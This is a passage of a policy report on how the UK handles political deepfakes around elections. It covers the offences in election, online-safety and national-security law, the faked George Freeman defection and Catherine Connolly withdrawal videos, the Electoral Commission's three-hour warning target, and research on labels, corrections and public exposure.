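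Another option is to regulate how platforms run their services during elections. The Jo Cox Foundation's *Representation of the People Bill 2026 Second Reading* (2026), a briefing from a charity that campaigns against the abuse of politicians, calls for a code of practice for social media platforms. A code could require platforms to staff an election desk and answer the Commission by a deadline, without letting any public body choose which posts to delete. The EU already has a code backed by law, and the Irish results suggest that a British version would need firm deadlines and penalties to achieve much.

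As of early December 2026, the Commission still has no power to make platforms take down content. The Representation of the People Bill would strengthen its enforcement powers and extend the rules on "imprints", the notices that say who is behind campaign material. Full Fact (2026) told MPs in March that these changes were not enough. In later evidence, Full Fact said amendments on online safety had failed because they fell outside the bill's scope. There is no public sign that ministers plan to add a takedown power while the bill is in the House of Lords.

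Even a late change of mind might not help at the next May elections. In Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill (First sitting)* (2026), Peter Stanyon of the Association of Electoral Administrators asks for changes in electoral law to be in place six months before any major poll. That deadline has already passed for May 2027. The convention exists mainly to protect the people who run polling stations. They would have no part in takedown orders, so Parliament could reasonably make an exception, but the Commission would still need time to write procedures and agree them with the platforms.

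## Police referral and the law on political deepfakes

The Commission can also send a deepfake to the police, though no prosecution from the pilot appears to have become public. Police can trace whoever posted a clip, which the Commission's analysts don't attempt. But the UK has no specific offence of making a non-sexual deepfake of a politician, so to investigate, officers have to find an existing offence that fits.

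### False statements about a candidate

The closest fit is usually section 106 of the *Representation of the People Act 1983*. A prosecutor has to prove that someone:

- made or published a false statement of fact
- about a candidate's personal character or conduct
- before or during an election
- in order to affect a candidate's chances of winning.

The accused has a defence if they believed the statement and can show reasonable grounds for doing so, which protects many people who share a convincing fake in good faith.

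The penalty is normally a fine. In 1998 a journalist had to pay £250 for falsely claiming online that a candidate in the previous year's general election was gay, according to Press Gazette's *The law, the election and thumping voters* (2001). A winning candidate can lose the seat. In 2010 an election court overturned the result in Oldham East and Saddleworth because the winner, Labour's Phil Woolas, had falsely accused a rival of courting extremists.

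Section 106 covers false claims about a candidate's personal character but not about their politics. *Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983*, a review of the case law by the barristers McCafferty, Zang and Dorfman Mohajer, is built around that distinction. A faked clip of a candidate using a racial slur is about character, while one of the same candidate promising to close the library is about policy and so probably falls outside the offence, even if it loses the candidate more votes.

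It is also unclear whether a deepfake counts as a "statement". Full Fact's *Second reading briefing* points out that Parliament wrote the offence with printed leaflets in mind, and that the section does not mention synthetic audio or cloned voices. A court would quite possibly accept that someone who passes off a fake video as real is stating that the candidate said those words. But no British court seems to have ruled on this, and a police force with limited time may not want to be the first to test it.

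The same section also makes it an offence to publish a false statement that a candidate has withdrawn, but only if the person publishing it knows it is false and does so to help another candidate win.

Full Fact also wants ministers to clarify how the law on undue influence applies to deepfakes. Undue influence is a separate election offence that mainly concerns pressure on voters, but since Parliament rewrote it in 2022 it has also covered acts designed to deceive people about how an election is run. A video giving the wrong polling date would fit this offence better than section 106.

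### False communications

Section 179 of the Online Safety Act 2023, in Part 10 (*Communications offences*), makes it an offence to send a message containing information the sender knows is false, if the sender intends it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience and has no reasonable excuse. The likely audience is anyone who could foreseeably see the message, including after someone forwards it. The offence applies at any time, not just around elections.

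The maximum sentence is six months in prison, a fine or both, according to the barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row.

The offence depends on what the sender intended. Someone who knowingly posts a fake video and fools a whole constituency commits it only if they also meant to cause psychological or physical harm. Losing an election because of a lie is a serious harm, but it does not count as psychological or physical harm.

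### Foreign interference

The *National Security Act 2023* has much heavier penalties, with up to 14 years in prison for foreign interference. The offence requires prohibited conduct, a link to a foreign power, and either an intention to interfere with something the Act protects, such as how people take part in an election, or recklessness about doing so.

Prohibited conduct includes coercion and anything that is already an offence. It also includes misrepresentation, so a deepfake that someone passes off as real would normally qualify. The link to a foreign power is much harder to show, because a single clip from a new account rarely reveals who paid for it.

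At the Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2026, the chair, Emily Thornberry, raised the case of 1,300 fake accounts, run from Iran, that had posed as Scottish nationalists and disappeared when Iran's internet went down. She read out a letter in which Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, called the three conditions "a high bar". The online safety minister, Kanishka Narayan, disagreed, saying that platforms need only reasonable grounds to infer foreign interference, not conclusive proof. When Thornberry asked for an example of a platform removing such material under the new law, he could not give one. An official then said that platforms did remove some and published part of the evidence.

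Narayan was describing when a platform must act. The police have a harder job, since a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt.

### Suing for defamation

A candidate can also sue for defamation without involving the police. Mortimer points out that suing is expensive and that the account behind a deepfake is often anonymous. A lawsuit is also too slow to help before polling day. According to Local Government Lawyer, courts have refused since the 1890s to block publication before trial if the publisher intends to argue that the statement is true.

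Section 106 was meant to fill this gap. It lets a candidate ask the High Court or county court, before any trial, for an injunction that forbids someone to repeat a false statement about the candidate's character or conduct. The candidate needs only "prima facie proof", meaning evidence that would show the statement is false if nobody answered it. A sworn denial and the original footage might be enough.

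Three days before the election, an injunction could help a candidate far more than a conviction the following spring. But the injunction would be against whoever made or published the statement, and strangers may already have reposted the clip. The candidate would still need the platform's help to remove the copies.

### Scotland and Wales

Section 106 covers the whole UK, including Scottish council elections. The CPS's *Election Offences* (2019), guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, explains that other legislation extends the 1983 Act's offences to elections for mayors and for the Welsh Assembly, now the Senedd. The rules for Scottish Parliament elections have their own version of the false statement offence. Faking a remark by a candidate could therefore have been an election offence in any of the contests on 7 May 2026.

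The *Online Safety Act 2023* creates the false communications offence for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but not for Scotland. Scottish prosecutors still have an older offence of sending false messages to cause annoyance, inconvenience or needless anxiety, which is easier to prove than the intention to cause harm that the 2023 offence requires.

Neither section 106 nor section 179 covered the fake video of a Scottish Labour councillor that Meta refused to remove. Section 106 did not apply because the councillor was not standing in an election, and section 179 does not extend to Scotland. The older offence might have applied, if police could find the person behind the post and show why they made it.

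### Two clips, three offences

Suppose an anonymous account posts a fake video of a council candidate withdrawing two days before the vote. Another posts a voice-cloned recording of a different candidate insulting disabled residents. In both cases, the police would first have to find out who was responsible. The table shows what would probably be hardest to prove after that.

| Offence | Fake withdrawal | Faked offensive remark |
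|---|---|---|
| False statement about a candidate | That the person wanted to help another candidate win | That the candidate never said it |
| False communications | That the person meant to cause psychological or physical harm | The same, although a cruel clip is some evidence of it |
| Foreign interference | A link to a foreign power | A link to a foreign power |

The withdrawal is easy to prove false because the candidate is still standing, but motive is harder to prove. A rival's campaign worker who posted the video would have an obvious reason to want someone else elected, but a bored teenager would not, and a hostile state might only want to cause confusion. If the video also announces that the election is cancelled, as the Irish fake of Catherine Connolly did, it may not help any particular candidate.

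Section 106 covers a false claim that a candidate has withdrawn only if the person behind it supports a rival. This is a strange gap, because the claim does the same damage if that person just enjoys causing trouble. The offence of undue influence might cover the troublemaker if a court agreed that the claim deceives voters about how the election is run. Parliament could remove the doubt by making it an offence to knowingly publish such a claim, whatever the motive.

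Motive is easier to establish with the insulting remark, because few people would fake a recording of a candidate mocking disabled residents in election week without wanting to cost that candidate votes. Falsity is harder to prove, especially if the recording seems to come from a private dinner. Section 106 is likely to work best when the faker has used traceable footage or has placed the candidate somewhere they can prove they weren't.

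### The fake defection of George Freeman

The best-known British case was unrelated to an election. In October 2025 a lip-sync fake video spread online in which George Freeman, the Conservative MP for Mid Norfolk, appeared to announce that he was joining Reform UK and to call this the biggest decision of his political career.

In *Video of George Freeman MP announcing defection to Reform UK is fake*, Full Fact matched Freeman's clothes and the background to a video about Covid-19 that he had posted on YouTube in April 2020, when Reform UK was still called the Brexit Party. Full Fact also noticed that the voice was stiff and unusually even.

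Freeman denied the defection at once, but some people then asked whether the denial was fake too. Thousands of his constituents had seen the video, by his account in *I was the victim of an AI deepfake*. Meta told him the video did not break its guidelines.

Norfolk Police recorded the video as a possible false communications offence and opened an investigation. By early November they had decided it was not a crime, as White (2025) reports in *Norfolk Tory MP told fake video is not a crime*. A spokeswoman said the circumstances did not meet the legal criteria for the offence, but she did not say which criteria were unmet.

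The main obstacle to prosecution was most likely proving an intention to cause harm. The anonymous creator denied supporting Reform and claimed to have made the video to show that people can't tell fact from fiction. *Fake AI video of Norfolk MP sparks police action* (Robson and Sennitt, 2025) mentions another clip in which Freeman appeared to join Labour. If the same person made both, that would support the creator's explanation. The explanation may still be untrue, but a prosecutor would have had to disprove it.

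An article in LabourList (2025) argued, fairly, that the wrong was clear because the creator intended to deceive, but deceit alone is not an offence under section 179. Section 106 did not apply either, because no election was under way and Freeman was not a candidate. Even during a campaign, a court might have treated a change of party as political rather than personal.

Freeman says the police told him there was a gap in the law, and that they and the Crown Prosecution Service would like to be able to prosecute what he calls identity theft. He told the BBC that it was time to criminalise the spread of malicious deepfakes. In PoliticsHome's *As the first MP to be deepfaked*, he also proposes a general right to identity protection. He cites Denmark, which has proposed using copyright law to give people stronger rights over their own likeness. Such a right would be easier to defend than a law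 for politicians alone because it would protect everyone.

### Proposals for the Representation of the People Bill

Freeman and the Labour MP Emily Darlington were among about six MPs who planned amendments to the elections bill before the government introduced it, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Racing To Tackle AI Deepfakes Ahead Of The Next Elections*. In 2024 the joint committee on national security had already asked the next government to consider making harmful political deepfakes illegal.

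A more modest approach is to update section 106. In April 2025 the Commission asked for the offence to explicitly cover digitally manipulated statements. The Speaker's Conference, a group of MPs that examined threats to candidates, then recommended making the offence easier to enforce and considering whether it should extend beyond personal character and conduct.

Full Fact wants official guidance first on whether the existing offences cover AI-generated content, and an amendment if they don't. A briefing on the website of the think tank Demos had also questioned in January 2026 whether they do. Guidance would be quick and cheap to produce, but it would not bind a court. An amendment stating that "statement" includes a false recording would be safer, and could be one line long.

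Full Fact also proposes making section 106 a "priority offence" under the Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take steps to prevent it, as they already must with foreign interference. This could help with faked remarks, because a platform can more easily infer that a fake attacking a candidate in election week is meant to lose them votes than that it is meant to cause psychological harm. It would help less with a private recording that might be real.

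**Labelling**, by contrast, would apply to content that campaigners admit to making. Full Fact wants campaigners to mark any material that alters a political figure's voice or image, and to name the promoter and party behind it. Those who don't would face civil penalties rather than prosecution. The Commission has suggested that platforms also require labels on AI-altered content during elections.

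A legal duty to label would catch a careless party but not an anonymous account, whose owner has no reason to comply. It is still worth having because politicians share AI videos too. PoliticsHome cites one that Robert Jenrick, then the Conservatives' shadow justice secretary, shared in November 2025. It showed the Justice Secretary, David Lammy, in a clown costume in the Commons. Nobody was likely to think it was real, but future videos may be harder to recognise as jokes.

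Before the 2024 general election, Darren Hughes, chief executive of the Electoral Reform Society, signed a joint letter asking political parties to agree guidelines on using AI in campaigns. The consumer campaigner Martin Lewis and the Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales also signed, according to the society's *Four steps to protect our elections from AI interference*. The guidelines would not need a definition of a deepfake that would hold up in court, and parties could adopt them within weeks. But they would depend on parties being willing to criticise their own side, and they would not bind supporters who act alone.

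Full Fact wants the government's planned code of conduct for campaigners written into law, with minimum standards on honesty and the use of AI. Ministers had promised a code in July 2025 but left it out of the bill. Under Full Fact's proposal, compliance would be compulsory and an independent committee would rule on breaches. That would give the code more force, but the committee would have to decide within days whether a party had been honest, which the Commission has avoided doing.

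Full Fact also wants the Commission to have stronger investigative powers. For deepfakes, the most useful would be the power to make platforms quickly disclose who controls an account, because no one can be convicted of any of the offences until they are identified. Using this power would need a judge's approval or a similar check, since it could also unmask a whistleblower or a council employee who criticises a candidate.

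These measures will do little about material made abroad. PoliticsHome reports that research by the non-profit Reset Tech found more than 150 YouTube channels, created within a year, pushing anti-Labour stories. Full Fact's Mark Frankel told the site that many people making such videos may not be based in the UK. Even if a British police force identified someone abroad who made one, it might have no practical way to bring a case.

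### The government's case against a ban

The peers who wanted a ban on political deepfakes argued for one in a Lords debate on 30 November 2026, in which, Mortimer reports, the Labour peer Ayesha Hazarika cited the Connolly and Freeman videos. The government refused because there is no "reliable" way to tell what is real online. That objection to a criminal offence is weaker than it sounds, because a court does not have to rely on a detector. It can hear from the person in the video, compare the clip with original footage, examine the suspect's computer, and question people who were in the room. Full Fact used Freeman's own YouTube channel to show that the video of him was fake. Everyone knew that video was false, but the investigation still ended without a charge.

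An offence also does not have to depend on whether AI made a clip. An impressionist or an ordinary video editor could produce the same lie, while a candidate may use AI to remove traffic noise from a genuine speech. The test in section 106 is already whether a statement is false. A new offence could likewise cover recordings that someone knows to be false and presents as real.

Parliament has also legislated against sexually explicit deepfakes, including their creation, without waiting for perfect detection. The comparison with political deepfakes is limited, because sharing an intimate image without consent is wrong whether the image is real or fake, so a court may not need to know which it is. It matters much more whether a political clip is real, since voters should be able to hear a genuine recording of a candidate's racism.

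The government's reason is much stronger against a ban that platforms must enforce within hours. Moderators cannot call witnesses or seize a laptop, and detectors make too many mistakes on political video to substitute for an investigation. Ministers could reasonably reject automatic removal for this reason and still support a narrow offence that police investigate after the vote.

### Free speech

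Free speech is a better argument against a broad ban. A law against AI videos of politicians would cover Jenrick's clown video unless it exempted satire, and could cover a candidate's own AI campaign film unless it exempted videos made with the subject's consent. Freeman says his proposals are not meant to curb satire, and Full Fact wants any amendment to protect parody and legitimate political expression. Both aims are sensible, but an exemption for satire leaves the police to decide whether a joke is obvious enough, possibly while its target is complaining to them.

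Candidates could also use the threat of a police investigation as a campaign tactic. A candidate damaged by a genuine recording could report it as a deepfake and tell reporters that the police were investigating. The election might be over before officers closed the case. Section 106 already creates some of this risk, and an offence that covered false claims about politics as well as character would create much more.

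A defensible offence would therefore cover only realistic recordings that the person knows to be false and presents as genuine to mislead voters. It would exclude opinions, captions and obvious jokes. It would have covered the Freeman video only if it also applied outside elections and prosecutors could prove an intention to mislead, not just to make a point about gullibility.

### Where the bill stands

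A committee of MPs took evidence on the bill in March 2026. Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary debates, lists Azzurra Moores of Demos and Chris Morris of Full Fact among the witnesses on 18 March. The Commons printed an amended version on 27 April and reintroduced the bill in the new session on 14 May, according to UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026).

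MPs considered the bill again on 2 September. Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) records a new clause from that day to stop parties accepting donations in cryptoassets. The Lords received the bill the next day and were still debating it at the end of November.

As of early December 2026, ministers have not publicly accepted a new deepfake offence. Peers can still press for one, but the Commons can reverse any vote they win against the government. An amendment making clear that section 106 covers false recordings probably has a better chance than a ban, because the Commission has already asked for that change and it does not depend on detecting AI.

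## Warning candidates and informing voters

The Commission can warn candidates and publish correct information about an election without anyone's permission. It can phone a candidate or announce that a poll is going ahead even if a platform refuses a removal request or the police drop a case. When Eichler asked what would happen if a platform refused to act, Rangarajan said the Commission's role was to alert the right organisations quickly, preserve the evidence, and make sure the public had accurate information about the electoral process.

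A candidate who learns early about a deepfake can post a denial, look for the original footage, tell canvassers what to say, and call the local paper before it runs the story. The Commission can do some of this itself, but it doesn't know where the candidate was at the time of the supposed event or who else was there.

### The three-hour target

Rangarajan wants candidates and parties to hear about a deepfake within three hours of its first appearance, "because that's the sort of time for it to go viral", Ball reports. This seems to be a rule of thumb, since some clips spread widely in minutes and others go unnoticed for days until a popular account shares them. The target covers only clips serious enough to meet the Commission's thresholds for notifying someone.

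The Commission does not appear to have published how long its warnings took during the pilot, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met the target. In October, Ball said the Commission was still developing the three-hour system.

Under its "perpetrator neutral" approach, the Commission warns the candidate without first finding out who made the clip, so a fake from a foreign state gets the same first response as one from a teenager. This also keeps the Commission from hinting, days before a vote, that a rival party is to blame.

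If nobody later investigates who is behind the clips, a system that treats each one separately could miss a connection between them. Ten clips that would be a nuisance coming from ten strangers may be the start of a campaign if they come from one organised group. The Commission can avoid missing the connection by saving account details when it sends the warning and leaving the tracing to the police or security agencies.

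### The false video of Catherine Connolly

The Irish video that the Commission often cites is a good test of the three-hour target because officials found it almost at once. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) describes the video, which imitates a news bulletin from RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster. A fake newsreader announces that Connolly has withdrawn, and a fake Connolly confirms it "with great regret" while someone in an invented crowd calls out "No, Catherine." A fake political correspondent then says that Friday's election is cancelled and that the rival candidate, Heather Humphreys, will become president automatically.

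The Facebook account that posted it was called "RTÉ News AI", a clue that a viewer scrolling on a phone could easily overlook.

Art O'Leary, who runs Ireland's electoral commission, later gave some of the times to a parliamentary committee, as reported in the Irish Examiner's *Stopping deepfake videos from going viral is like 'whack-a-mole'*. The table combines these times with press accounts.

| Time (October 2025) | What happened |
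|---|---|
| Tuesday 21st, late evening | The video appears after a televised debate between the candidates |
| About 10.30pm | The Irish commission spots it, within minutes of its going online |
| Before midnight | The Irish commission asks Meta to review it urgently |
| Wednesday 22nd, morning | Meta suspends the Facebook account; similar videos are still on YouTube |
| During Wednesday | YouTube's copies come down; Connolly's denial is in the news |
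| Friday 24th | Ireland votes, and Connolly wins |

Accounts differ on when the video came down and what prompted Meta to act. O'Leary said Meta had suspended the account by the time everyone got out of bed. The Irish Times reported that the video stayed up for almost 12 hours, which would mean until about 10 a.m. It also says Meta acted after hearing from a journalist at the Irish Independent, while the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* credits the electoral commission. Both may have contributed.

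The reports also differ on how far the video spread. The Irish Times reported almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares on Facebook, but The Journal reported more than 160,000 Facebook views. One figure may cover a single upload and the other several copies, since RTÉ refers to more than one video. The Irish Examiner says people also saw it tens of thousands of times on X.

Connolly called the video "a disgraceful attempt to mislead voters" and said she was "absolutely still a candidate". Her campaign reported it to the platforms and complained formally to Ireland's electoral commission, asking for the video to be clearly labelled as well as removed. The commission urged voters to be cautious about what they saw online. The country's media regulator contacted Meta and reminded it of its duties under EU law.

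Connolly won with 914,000 first-preference votes, according to the Irish Examiner's *Presidential election faced online threats amid sustained attacks on democracy worldwide*, but the video may still have lost her votes. A poll the week before had put her on 38% and Humphreys on 20%, so she could have lost many votes and still won.

Under the British target, the Irish commission would have had to warn Connolly's campaign by about 1.30am. It was fast enough to do that, since it found the video and contacted Meta within about an hour and a half. Tens of thousands of people still saw the video. A warning by 1.30am would have helped the campaign publish a denial before breakfast, but it would not have stopped the video from spreading overnight.

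Ireland was also an easy case because the fake was about Connolly, a front-runner whom journalists were following, and she could disprove it by appearing in public.

### Where three hours could go

The Commission has not published a timetable for its steps. The one below is an illustration of how it could divide the three hours.

| Step | Time allowed | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 45 minutes | The system checks a platform only now and then, or the post doesn't name the candidate |
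| Scoring | 15 minutes | Many long videos arrive together |
| Review | 75 minutes | The analyst is asleep, busy, or can't find the original footage |
| Contact | 45 minutes | The phone number is wrong or nobody answers |

Scoring should be the quickest step, because computers can process many clips at once. Collection is less predictable. Searching a platform once an hour adds an average delay of half an hour. If the clip began in a private WhatsApp group, it may already be too late to respond when the first public copy appears.

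Review probably causes the longest delays, mainly because analysts are not always on duty. If they work from nine to five on weekdays and each step takes exactly the time in the table, a clip reaches them an hour after someone posts it, and they need two more hours to review it and contact the candidate. Only clips posted between 8am and 2pm on a weekday would meet the target, which covers 30 of the 168 hours in a week, or 18%. If staff worked from 7am to 11pm every day, the share would rise to 58%. The Connolly video would still have missed the target, because it appeared at about 10.30pm.

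Round-the-clock cover would be expensive all year but affordable for the last week or two of a campaign, especially with one person on call at night. The software flagged only 147 items in the whole pilot, so that person would have had little to do most nights.

Contacting candidates is the easiest step to prepare for. Party headquarters can supply a night-time phone number and pass warnings on to their candidates. Independents are harder to reach, and with more than 25,000 candidates standing, the Commission can't collect numbers after a deepfake appears. Returning officers already take contact details at nomination and could ask for an emergency number then.

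Rangarajan's target counts time from the first post, which is the right measure for the candidate. Counting from when the clip was collected would make the system look much faster without helping anyone sooner. The Commission could publish the typical delay at each step without naming candidates.

### When a public correction helps

The main danger of a public correction is that, unlike a private warning to one person, it reaches many people who have never seen the fake. In an invented example, 2,000 people have seen a false clip and half of them believe it. A correction reaches all of them and changes the minds of 600. It also reaches 100,000 people who had never heard of the clip, and 1% of them, or 1,000 people, later half-remember the false claim as true. The correction has therefore increased the number of believers by 400. If 50,000 people had already seen the clip and half believed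 it, the same correction would have changed the minds of 15,000, and publishing it would clearly have been right.

Later studies have mostly failed to support the older worry that a correction makes people hold a false belief more firmly, so the Commission need not be afraid to correct something voters have already seen.

Speed also matters when informing voters. The best large-scale evidence comes from X, where users can write a "community note" that appears beneath a misleading post. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared posts that received a note with similar posts that did not. Once a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46% and likes by about 44%. But over a post's whole life, notes cut reposts by only about 12%, because most of the sharing had happened before they arrived. The gap between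 the two repost figures is large enough to take seriously, although this was not a randomised experiment and few of the posts concerned British elections.

The risk that a correction will spread the falsehood is smallest for falsehoods about voting, because the Commission can publish the true fact without mentioning the fake. But a statement that a candidate never insulted disabled residents repeats the allegation, so it should usually wait until the clip has spread widely or a journalist asks about it.

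Some fakes are better left unanswered. In the last weeks of the Irish campaign, popular videos showed Connolly saying that she was a Freemason and would kick all the Irish out. Few viewers can have taken this literally, and an official denial would mostly have brought the joke to more people's attention.

A correction also has to reach the people who saw the fake. The platforms are best placed to arrange that, because they know who watched a video and could show those users a link to official information. In Ireland, they left up half of what researchers reported, and O'Brien and Culloty found that they were also poor at directing users to authoritative sources. The Commission can't count on them, so it needs local newspapers, councils and candidates to pass the correction on.

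The Commission is probably a better messenger than the parties. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026), only 9% of UK adults trusted political parties to provide accurate information, and 86% did not. By contrast, the Commission's research after the Senedd election found that 86% of voters in Wales were confident that the election was well run, according to Betteley. That confidence must make voters more likely to believe officials about a video, though it doesn't guarantee that they will.

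### Warnings in advance

The Commission can also tell voters what to expect before any fake appears, which researchers call "prebunking". *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) tested this in survey experiments in the United States and Brazil. Some participants read in advance about false fraud claims and the security measures that protect elections. Others read corrections from people with no obvious reason to defend the result, such as politicians from the side disputing it. Both approaches raised confidence in elections and reduced belief in fraud.

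A follow-up experiment tested the facts about security separately from the warning that false claims were coming, and the facts worked at least as well on their own. This suggests that the Commission would do better to explain that candidates can't formally withdraw after the deadline than to tell everyone to beware of deepfakes. However, the experiments dealt with claims of fraud, and the result may not carry over to fake video.

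General warnings may also do some harm, because a campaign that taught voters to doubt every video could increase the distrust it was meant to reduce. In Full Fact's poll, 80% of people were concerned about political misinformation. Of those, 42% said it had affected their confidence that elections are free and fair, and 27% said it had affected how likely they were to vote. These answers are self-reported and may be exaggerated.

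### What AI labels do

A label is a smaller intervention than a correction, and experiments suggest that the label's wording matters. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed misleading AI-made images to 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Some labels described how the image was made, and others warned that it could mislead. Every label reduced belief in the claim that went with the image, but labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would like or share the post.

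Readers can take a "made with AI" label to mean that the content is false. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made headlines seem less accurate even when they were true and a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. An AI label therefore does little to counter a lie and is slightly unfair to a candidate who used AI honestly.

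Labels sometimes have no measurable effect. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy. Reading it shifted their views by nearly 10 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between arguments labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or not labelled. The messages argued for a position and did not fake an event, so the result bears more on AI-written leaflets than on deepfakes.

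The experiments most worrying for a candidate used video. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants first read a warning that the video was fake, but many of them still relied on the confession when they judged the person, including some who believed the warning.

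A faked offensive remark is much like a faked confession, so a correction probably won't fully restore the candidate's reputation. A faked announcement that a candidate has withdrawn should be easier to correct, because voters who learn that the candidate is still standing can vote for them, whatever impression the video left.

### How well people recognise deepfakes

According to Full Fact's report, 3% of UK adults "find it very easy" to tell whether a video is genuine or AI-generated. The figure comes from a YouGov survey of a nationally representative sample at the end of March 2026, which asked people how easy they find the task but didn't test them on any videos. The Independent's *UK democracy under 'immense strain'* (2026) misreports the figure in its headline as "just 3% of voters able to tell", although the article itself gives the correct wording.

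Many of the other 97% may find the task fairly easy, or hard but possible, so the poll does not show that they would fail a test. Some of the 3% are surely overconfident.

In tests, people have been only slightly more accurate at detecting deepfakes than the 50% expected from guessing. Das reported 54% for recent AI images. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers and put average accuracy at about 56%, or 57% for video. Most of those papers used fakes from older generators, so the task is probably harder now.

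Another figure that circulated on polling day came from Veriff, a company that sells identity checks and so gains from alarming results. According to Osman, in *Elections day study finds one in three Britons fail to identify deepfakes*, Veriff found that nearly one in three UK adults did worse than random guessing. This is less alarming than it sounds. If everyone guessed on a ten-question test, about 38% would get fewer than five right by chance, so "nearly one in three" is what one would expect from people who are slightly better than guessing.

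Voters have more information available to them than the participants in these tests. They can see who posted a clip, look for the story on a news site, or wait a few hours. For someone who saw the Connolly video, checking RTÉ's website would have been much more reliable than studying the newsreader's mouth. Official advice should therefore focus on where to check a claim, because tips about odd hands or stiff voices go out of date with each new generator.

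### Dismissing real recordings as fake

Once voters know that deepfakes exist, a politician caught on tape can claim that the tape is a deepfake, a benefit researchers call the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments that measured this benefit among more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, some followed by an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as false. That response won back more support than an apology or silence did.

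Such a denial worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video. The video result is less reassuring now, because the experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available. People who now see fake video every week may be more likely to believe the denial.

An official checker might deter some candidates from falsely calling a genuine recording a deepfake. If the Commission then published a longer version from the council's own webcast, the candidate would have to explain the lie as well as the recording. Voters would also have somewhere to turn besides the two campaigns, which each have an obvious interest in the answer.

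The checker can't always give an answer. For an audio recording of a private dinner, the Commission might have to say it doesn't know whether it is genuine, and the candidate would quote this as if it had cleared them.

Confirming that a recording is genuine is also more political than exposing a fake, because it amounts to saying that a candidate has lied to voters, perhaps two days before they vote. The pilot was set up to look for fakes and had no stated role in authenticating genuine recordings.

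If the Commission publicly exposes some fakes, people may also assume that any clip it hasn't mentioned is real. It could reduce this risk by stating each time that it has not checked every clip. For disputed recordings, it would do better to publish the evidence than a verdict alone, including the original footage if it exists, the names of any independent experts, and a clear statement of what the evidence cannot establish. A candidate could still call the recording fake, but would also have to dispute the published evidence.

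## Measuring exposure and effect on the elections

Voters reported far more deepfakes in spring 2026 than the pilot found. The Commission referred ten items to platforms or the police, while about one in ten people surveyed in England said they had seen a deepfake. In a separate UK-wide poll, three in ten said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated content about a politician.

### What voters reported

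When it launched the pilot, the Electoral Commission said that around a quarter of voters surveyed recalled a deepfake from the 2024 general election. Its figure for the 2026 elections was about one in ten in England, according to Lowther, and 12% in Wales, according to Betteley. The Commission published the Welsh results on 14 September (Price, 2026, *Record turnout at Senedd election but concerns grow over abuse and misinformation*). None of these accounts gives the number of people surveyed or the exact question. If the Commission surveyed about 1,000 people in each country, chance alone could explain the gap between 10% and 12%.

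No figure for Scottish voters' exposure to deepfakes appears to have been reported. After the count, the Electoral Commission said it would collect evidence from voters for its autumn report on the Scottish Parliament election. *Fake News, Real Concern* (Carman, 2026) describes the nearest substitute, a survey by the academic Scottish Election Study. Between 11 and 18 February, YouGov surveyed 1,517 people aged 16 or over and asked a random half of them how much influence they expected deepfakes to have on the May result. Most had heard of deepfakes and many were concerned, but the question was about what people expected, not what they had seen.

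Lepper (2026) reports in *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* that 30% of respondents to a poll for Demos recalled a video, recording or picture about a candidate or politician that was a deepfake or AI-generated. Cooke (2026) adds that 16% reported more than five encounters and 39% were unsure whether they had seen any. Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* describes the poll as an online survey of 2,005 UK adults, conducted between 30 April and 6 May and weighted to match the population's make-up and politics. Extra interviews brought the samples in Scotland and Wales up to 1,000 each, so Opinium's separate Scottish tables are the best source for a Scottish figure.

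In the week before the 2024 general election, YouGov asked a still wider question for Ofcom. *Four in ten UK adults encountered misinformation or deepfakes* (Villegas, 2024) reports that more than 40% of UK adults had seen one or the other.

| Survey | People and dates | What they reported seeing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, 2024 | UK adults, the week before the general election | Misinformation or deepfakes | More than 40% |
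| Commission, 2024 | Voters, after the general election | A deepfake | About 25% |
| Demos and Opinium, 2026 | 2,005 UK adults, 30 April to 6 May | A deepfake or AI-generated content about a candidate or politician | 30% |
| Commission, 2026 | England, results published in September | Deepfake material | About 10% |
| Commission, 2026 | Wales, results published in September | Deepfake material | 12% |

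The drop from a quarter in 2024 to about a tenth in 2026 does not show that deepfakes have become rarer. A general election keeps party leaders, the most likely targets, in the national news for weeks, and most of the 2026 contests were for council seats. The number of claims in which fact-checkers at Full Fact suspected AI was involved rose from four in November 2024 to at least 27 in October 2025.

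### Reconciling 30% with 10%

Question wording probably explains most of the difference between the two 2026 figures. The Demos question covered any AI-generated picture of a politician, including an obvious joke or a flattering portrait by a supporter. Donald Trump was the most common subject, mentioned by 45%, followed by Keir Starmer (36%) and Nigel Farage (27%). These percentages must refer to the people who had seen something, since only 30% of the whole sample had. On that reading, about 14% of all adults had seen AI content about Trump, who was not a candidate, which is more than the share who reported deepfake material of any kind to the Commission in England.

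Much of this content was not hostile either. According to Cooke, only 56% of those who had seen some said it portrayed its subject negatively. Someone who had seen the labelled campaign videos that Full Fact found in Glasgow Southside would answer yes to the Demos question, though those videos fell outside the pilot.

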